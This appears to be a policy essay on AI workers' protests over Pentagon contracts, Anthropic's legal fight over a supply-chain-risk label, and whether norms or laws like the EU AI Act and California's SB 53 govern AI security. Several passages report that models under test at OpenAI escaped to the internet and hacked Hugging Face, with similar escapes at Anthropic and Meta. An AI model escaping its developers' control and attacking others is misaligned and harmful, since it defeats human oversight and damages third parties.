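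Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its timeline on a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February, arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

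On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts if its products might expose the armed forces to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

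Anthropic sued in two courts under two different laws, and the results conflict. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one version of the label, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors from doing any business with it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

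On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other version of the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for Hegseth to worry that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation, and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

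Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that employee pressure changes what companies do, because published accounts credit the decision to the company's leaders. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only after it had refused. The leaders may still have considered how their own staff would react. A company that recruits people by promising to be careful could lose many of them if it gave up its most prominent limits, and executives could see this without a petition.

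### OpenAI's apology and the July letter

OpenAI announced its own deal the day after Anthropic refused. Some employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google's did not. OpenAI also says that it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. It has published only part of the contract, so other clauses might weaken these assurances. The protests did not stop the deal, but they may have improved its terms. It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to employees, since Altman was also losing customers.

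In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The letter had more signatures than the one against Google's contract, but its signers also asked less of any single employer. Refusing a contract would give business to Google's rivals, whereas rules on the pace of development would slow the rivals too.

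Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. The letter may have encouraged them, or they may have favoured a slowdown already, so their support is weak evidence that pressure from employees influenced them.

### Why 2018 and 2026 turned out differently

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that technology workers have lost influence because companies are laying people off and cutting costs to spend the money on AI, which they think may even replace engineers. She also said that Google learned from Maven and made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

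Those closures make the number of signatures hard to interpret. Thousands signed in 2018 and about 1,000 in 2026. But the DeepMind researcher said many colleagues hadn't heard of the deal, because Google never clearly told staff about it, and some didn't know of the letter. The lower number could mean that fewer people objected, or only that fewer had the chance to sign.

Layoffs should weaken ordinary engineers more than leading AI researchers, whom companies still compete to hire. If the labour market were the main cause of employees' weakness, DeepMind's researchers should have won something from Google over its work with the Pentagon. They did win a concession on another matter when Google stopped enforcing its gag clause against former staff, which Breese credits partly to Sofia Liguori's resignation. But Google had little to lose by no longer enforcing the clause, and it could have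 lost a great deal by refusing the Pentagon. Even employees who are hard to replace may have only enough influence to win concessions that do the company little harm.

The Pentagon announced agreements about classified networks with eight companies on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's leaders could therefore reasonably say that refusing would not keep AI out of classified systems. The agreements may also have weakened the threat to resign, because a researcher who left Google over its contract would find similar contracts at OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

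But competition explains less than it seems to. If others will supply the military anyway, a company that cares mainly about keeping its staff could refuse and let its rivals have the work. Turner thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have held out together if Google had shown some independence earlier. The companies faced a collective action problem, because each had to decide without knowing what the others would do.

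The threat of government punishment probably matters more. Google signed about eight weeks after Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Beatrice Nolan notes that Google could now argue that refusing the government's terms carried significant legal and business risks. Such a threat can outweigh pressure from staff. Suppose a contract would earn a company $100 million, but signing it would drive away 100 researchers who cost $2 million each to replace. Replacing them would cost $200 million, so the company should refuse. But if refusing also carries a 10% chance of a blacklisting that would cost $3 billion, the expected cost of refusing rises from $100 million to $400 million, and the company should sign. Signing would have to drive away 200 researchers for the two choices to cost the same.

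In the example, the employees care as much as before and are equally hard to replace, but they lose because somebody else is putting more pressure on the company. This fits what happened in spring 2026, but not the revision of the AI principles, which came 11 months before Hegseth's directive. Google had already decided it wanted to be free to take on more military work, whether because of the new administration, the war in Ukraine, the money or a change of mind.

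In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The reviewers had a specific product to judge, an autonomous drone swarm, whereas a contract for any lawful purpose names no particular use and so gives reviewers much less to object to. Google also risked less by leaving an optional contest than it would have by defying the defence secretary over a term he wanted in every contract.

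It is hardest to isolate the effect of leaders' convictions. Turner concludes that ethics prevailed at Anthropic but not at DeepMind. Amodei did accept a large loss that he could have avoided by giving in, but the two companies also had different things at stake. Google has far more business with the government and faces antitrust cases, as Turner warned colleagues in a memo predicting that it would sign. Google had also refused Hassabis's request for a semi-independent structure for DeepMind, and a leader with strong convictions but little authority may end up with the same contract as a leader without convictions.

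### What resignations do to the people who stay

Nearly a third of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons, but far fewer seem to have left Google. When Turner first published his account, he knew of one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security. Mayrhofer said that management had lost its moral compass and called the decision to leave "unavoidable" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Others may have resigned without saying so publicly, and many employees may not see a general contract as work on autonomous weapons.

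More resignations followed. By October the BBC had spoken to several people who had left DeepMind or were leaving because of military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned that month. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the interviews, reports Kirsch's complaint that Google seemed to have no control over how the Pentagon used its AI and to know little about how it was deployed. Google replied that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict rules against retaliation.

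Resignations change the balance of opinion among the remaining staff. Suppose 300 of a laboratory's 1,000 employees oppose a contract. If 60 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who accept it, opposition falls from 30% to 24%. To bring it back to 30%, the resignations would have to persuade 60 other employees to oppose the contract. The people who leave may also be the best organisers. Turner, who left in June, had recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief for Anthropic.

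A resignation can also persuade people, particularly when the person gives up money and publicly explains why. Colleagues who thought they were alone in their doubts learn that someone they respect shares them. They might instead conclude that objecting leads nowhere, or that a careful person should keep their job and work from within. Hassabis has defended wanting to help decide safety questions as they arise. Turner replies that this kind of involvement has produced no binding limits in the contract that mattered most. Turner may be right about this contract, although outsiders cannot see proposals that senior staff blocked before they reached the contract stage.

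No published study appears to have tracked the opinions of colleagues who remain after a resignation. Kirsch and Liguori resigned four months after Turner, but this is weak evidence that he influenced them, because they had been watching the same contract and might have left anyway.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

The Anthropic case may help show why Google and the others signed their Pentagon contracts. If the full appeals court overturns the label, refusing the Pentagon will become less risky for every AI company, and those that signed could ask for binding limits when their contracts come up for renewal. If they do, fear of punishment was probably a large part of why they signed. If they keep the same terms without complaint, money, competition or their leaders' own views would look more important. The test would be imperfect because the government has other ways to punish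 a company, and a new administration might change its demands at the same time.

Google's personnel records could show how much influence staff had. Researchers would check whether resignations after April rose more on the teams that build Gemini than on teams whose work the Pentagon does not use. They would also need to know how many job candidates turned Google down and how long it took to fill vacancies. If departures rose sharply and the company still did not change course, other considerations outweighed the loss of staff. Executives may have correctly judged that the 1,000 signatures would not lead to many resignations if hardly anyone left.

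Internal documents would show what the executives considered, and when. If they had decided to sign the deal before the staff letter arrived, the letter came too late to affect that decision, however hard its 600 signatories were to replace. If they delayed the deal or asked for stricter wording after Dean signed the brief, his support had some influence, even though Google eventually signed.

An independent group could study how resignations affect colleagues by surveying staff anonymously every few months, asking whether they oppose military contracts, whether they think most colleagues agree, and whether they would sign a protest letter. If private opposition stayed the same after a well-known researcher left, but more people realised how many others shared it, the resignation would have made the next protest easier to organise without changing anyone's opinion of the contracts. Following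 the same people over time would also show whether opposition fell only because the objectors had left.

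## Can professional norms hold without binding rules?

Google's leaders dropped their pledge on weapons when it no longer suited them, and their employees had no way to hold them to it. If professional norms are this easy to abandon, law may be the only way to make security part of an AI practitioner's job. But a law might lock in poor methods while the field is still working out better ones. Other professions have also had to choose between voluntary norms and binding rules.

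### The collective action problem

Boulanin and colleagues argue that governments should set minimum standards because responsible innovation is a collective action problem. They point out that safety researchers at OpenAI warned years ago that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety.

Suppose ten companies could each spend $10 million on testing. Each company's tests would prevent $30 million of damage to the industry's reputation, which the ten would have shared equally. A company that tests alone pays $10 million and gets back $3 million, so it loses $7 million. If all ten test, each pays $10 million and gets back $30 million, so it gains $20 million. A law could get all ten to test if the expected fine for skipping the tests was more than $7 million.

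Large AI companies say that they understand the technology best. They told SIPRI that they preferred light national regulation to anything run by the UN, and doubted that the UN could respond quickly enough. They like voluntary commitments because these are flexible, and they fear that strict rules would stifle innovation and help competitors in less regulated countries.

The case for flexibility is strongest when nobody yet knows which tests work. When OpenAI released its early language models, it had prepared for malware and political propaganda, but it had not expected people to use them for spam about a dubious medical product or for racist role-play. A law written at the time might have required the wrong tests, and every company would have wasted money on them ($10 million each, in one hypothetical example). Companies can also think of precautions that a regulator might not. Boston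 Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, developed its own ways to detect when someone has mounted a weapon on one.

The argument about foreign competitors is weaker. In the example, a law that covered only four of the ten companies would still leave each of those four $2 million better off, unless they lost customers to the other six. A small country might therefore be right to worry about acting alone, but few companies would want to leave the EU or US market.

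Recent US experience gives some support to both sides. A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Companies kept publishing safety frameworks, so the norm outlasted the rule. But Boulanin and colleagues also report that Meta and YouTube loosened some of their restrictions that year, and they conclude that a company's commitment can change quickly with the market or the government.

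### What medicine has that AI lacks

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the resemblance was misleading because medicine's principles have four supports that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, and the law and their professional codes oblige them to put that patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their companies' main duties are to shareholders. This has changed little even at Anthropic and OpenAI, which are now public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, but this gives a civilian injured by a drone no claim against the company. A common aim is also harder to find for security than for most ethical questions,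 because AI practitioners disagree about whether arming a democracy makes the world safer.

Medicine also has a long professional history, and scandals have made its standards stricter. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. In the Tuskegee study, American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and the outcry led to a federal law on research ethics in 1974. Mittelstadt thought AI had not been through anything comparable. The events of July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked another company, may have a similar effect. But most of AI's specific commitments still belong to individual companies, which is why Google could delete its own pledge. No hospital has that power over the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research ethics.

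Mittelstadt's point about methods is now the most outdated. In 2019 the AI field had no proven way to turn a principle such as "prevent harm" into instructions for an engineer. Many companies now have regular procedures for testing fairness, and the largest have teams that test for dangerous abilities. But methods for security are still immature. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has acknowledged that it is hard to say when a model "significantly" helps someone make a biological weapon.

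Finally, doctors are accountable as individuals. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, and the patient can sue. The ACM can expel a programmer who breaks its code of ethics, but the programmer can keep working. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies, which found that a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture. AI companies now face legal penalties that did not exist in 2019, but little has changed for individual practitioners.

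Medicine's record suggests that professional standards need outside support. Doctors ran the Tuskegee study for 40 years, despite a tradition of medical ethics dating back to ancient Greece.

### Physicists and the bomb

In 1939, before the war began, the nuclear physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold their results on chain reactions, but a group in Paris published anyway. The following year American physicists agreed that journals would hold back sensitive papers, and this voluntary censorship largely worked. Few laboratories could do the research, and most of the physicists feared a German bomb. Even so, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

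After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted laws as well as norms. They formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and lobbied Congress, which in 1946 put nuclear energy under a civilian commission instead of the army. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and these contacts contributed to the partial test ban treaty of 1963.

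Physicists' opinions had much less effect once a government had decided what to do. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered one anyway, enough physicists agreed to work on it, and the United States tested the bomb in 1952.

Stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons took treaties and inspections, and even these sometimes failed. India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq had signed the treaty but hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors then gained wider powers. They could also look for the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, whereas tracking a swarm algorithm would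 mean finding every copy of a file.

### Biologists since Asilomar

The best example of voluntary restraint comes from biology. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they largely did. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, made these precautions a condition of its grants.

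The pause held through norms alone, but it lasted only months and delayed a small field with few commercial interests. The organisers of Asilomar also left biological weapons off the agenda. A treaty banning such weapons came into force the same year as the conference, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Without enforcement, the binding rule restrained Soviet biologists no better than a norm would have.

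The question of misuse came back in 2011, when two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to leave out the details but later changed its mind, and both teams published their results. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year. From 2012 the US government introduced special reviews for federally funded research on the most dangerous microbes. It adopted a broader policy in 2024, but a year later President Trump ordered officials to replace it.

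These reviews mostly apply to federally funded research. In 2018 Canadian researchers funded by a drug company published an account of how they had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, using DNA ordered by mail. Grant conditions would leave the same gap in AI, because they could apply to the doctoral student with the swarm algorithm but not to a company that pays for its own research.

### Engineers and the licence

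American states began licensing engineers in 1907. Texas followed in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school killed nearly 300 people. The professional code requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount", and a state can take away the licence of an engineer who doesn't.

Some engineers have met this duty when no regulator was checking their work. In 1978 William LeMessurier realised that a New York skyscraper whose structure he had designed could collapse in a strong wind. He told the owners, who had it reinforced. But LeMessurier, the owners and city officials kept the danger from the public, who found out 17 years later.

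In 1981, two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel, killing 114 people. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers who had not properly checked a change to the design.

Most states, however, exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could cause the seals to fail. Their managers overruled them, and the engineers did not have the power to stop the launch. The shuttle Challenger broke apart after liftoff, killing its crew of seven.

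Mittelstadt proposes licensing developers too, starting with those who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. A licence would give engineers a good answer to the claim that someone else will build a system if they refuse, because the replacement would also risk losing a licence. Demand for licences has been low so far. An American licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

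A licence might also do little for international security. Licensed engineers lawfully design missiles, and the "public" they consider is usually the people who will use a bridge or live near a factory. A licensing board would first have to decide whether developers also have a duty to people in other countries. Hobbyists could also still post swarm algorithms without a licence.

### What privacy law did

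The closest evidence from AI is about privacy. Deng and colleagues found four surveys in which practitioners ranked the concerns of responsible AI, and privacy came first in all four. The other rankings varied, with fairness and transparency near the top in two surveys but below concerns such as safety and reliability in the other two.

Deng and colleagues link this result to privacy law, particularly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and a similar California law. In the early studies, many developers gave little thought to fairness, and the main concern they raised was privacy, because of these laws.

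None of the surveys tested whether the law caused practitioners to rank privacy first. Practitioners may care about privacy because their users do. In one survey, the general public gave it a higher priority than practitioners did. Guidance that nobody enforces can also have an effect, since Australian practitioners said their government's voluntary AI principles had shaped their awareness. But the law probably played some part, because privacy has the strongest laws behind it and came first all four times.

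The law seems to have made privacy a priority for practitioners without making them good at protecting it. One study in the review found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out an individual's data. If security followed the same pattern, a law would get practitioners to care about misuse, but they would still need training to assess it.

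### New duties to assess weapons and cyber risks

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to create such a duty. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). Article 55 requires companies to evaluate the most powerful models, try to make them misbehave and assess serious risks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes a code of practice that helps companies comply.

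AI companies had lobbied against a legal requirement to check whether their models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Boulanin and colleagues report that the EU's member states settled on a voluntary code, with no financial penalty for breaking it. But *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that the code does not replace the Act, which is binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with sales of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million. In the earlier example, even a 3% chance of a $300 million fine would make testing worthwhile.

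California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including help with weapons and large cyberattacks, and to report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own methods and lets the government check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would not be enough in the example unless a company expected to pay for several violations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

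The first serious test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

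This is evidence that norms can work where the law has a gap, although OpenAI may have expected the news to come out. In August the company, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI narrowly defined the incidents it wanted the law to cover. The request still fits SIPRI's argument, because a company that has already faced the consequences of disclosure benefits if its competitors have to disclose too.

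European officials responded to the hacks by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it has a research exemption. According to Stanciuc, formal investigations could begin in December.

### Whom the duties reach

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, so ordinary web developers encounter it at work. The new security duties apply to far fewer people. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and its main duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A handful of companies meet these thresholds, but the small firms SIPRI consulted rarely would, and neither would the student with the swarm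 algorithm.

Even at the largest companies, evaluators and lawyers will probably do the work these laws require, and an engineer who makes a model run faster may notice no difference. The laws may therefore strengthen the habit of leaving security to specialists, though they could influence other practitioners indirectly, for example if universities start teaching the methods employers need. No published study appears to have measured whether either law has changed what practitioners pay attention to.

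The prospect of a law can also change behaviour before anyone enforces it. Deng and colleagues report that companies wrote policies and created responsible AI jobs because they expected regulation. This might help an ordinary engineer, since "we will have to do this soon" is an easier argument to make to a manager than "we ought to do this".

### Compliance on paper

A company can meet a legal duty without changing its products. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, which already had laws on privacy or discrimination, Deng and colleagues found that companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. They compare this to the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers set up new personnel procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good faith even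 where little else had changed.

Security assessments could easily go the same way. Boulanin and colleagues criticize the EU's code for giving little concrete guidance on how to test for a risk or which risks to prioritize. Without a clear idea of what makes an assessment good, a company may well write a long one. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for fewer reports and require companies to show what they did about the risks they found.

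Regulators need their own experts to judge the answers, and few are available. Among the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the incident reports. People who move between companies and government bring useful knowledge, but they may be reluctant to be hard on a past or future employer.

### The military exemptions

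Both laws leave out much of what worries engineers who object to defence contracts. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A company may therefore have to assess whether a terrorist could use its model to plan an attack without having to consider whether an army should use it to choose targets.

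Governments can reply that armed forces already answer to elected leaders and the laws of war, and that a civilian AI regulator would know little about military matters. That is a fair reason to have someone else oversee military AI, but it means that civilian AI laws do little about an arms race between states, even if every company obeys them. The physicists' experience suggests that restraining an arms race would take agreements between governments, with some way to check that each side is keeping them.

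### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could repeat the surveys in which privacy ranked first, adding misuse for weapons and cyberattacks to the list of concerns. They would need to ask the same questions every year at companies covered by the new laws, at companies just too small to be covered, and in universities. If concern rose mainly at the covered companies, the laws would be the likely cause. If it rose everywhere at the same rate, news about hacking and war would be a better explanation. If it rose only among compliance staff, the laws would have created more specialists without making security part of everyone's job.

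Any comparison between the companies covered and the rest would be rough because so few are covered. It would help to start comparing them before a law takes effect, which is still possible in countries that have not yet passed one.

Surveys would not detect box-ticking, because someone whose job is filling in forms about misuse will probably say that misuse matters. A regulator could instead count how many assessments led a company to delay, restrict or change a model. If 200 assessments led to no changes, the models might all have been safe, or the assessments might have been worthless. Independent experts could check by redoing 20 of them, chosen at random.

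The best test of norms is what companies do when a rule disappears. The repeal of the American reporting order in 2025 was a poor test because the same companies had to prepare for European rules that were about to take effect. If Congress overrode state AI laws, researchers could check whether developers that sell only in the United States kept testing for weapons and cyber risks and publishing results that made them look bad.
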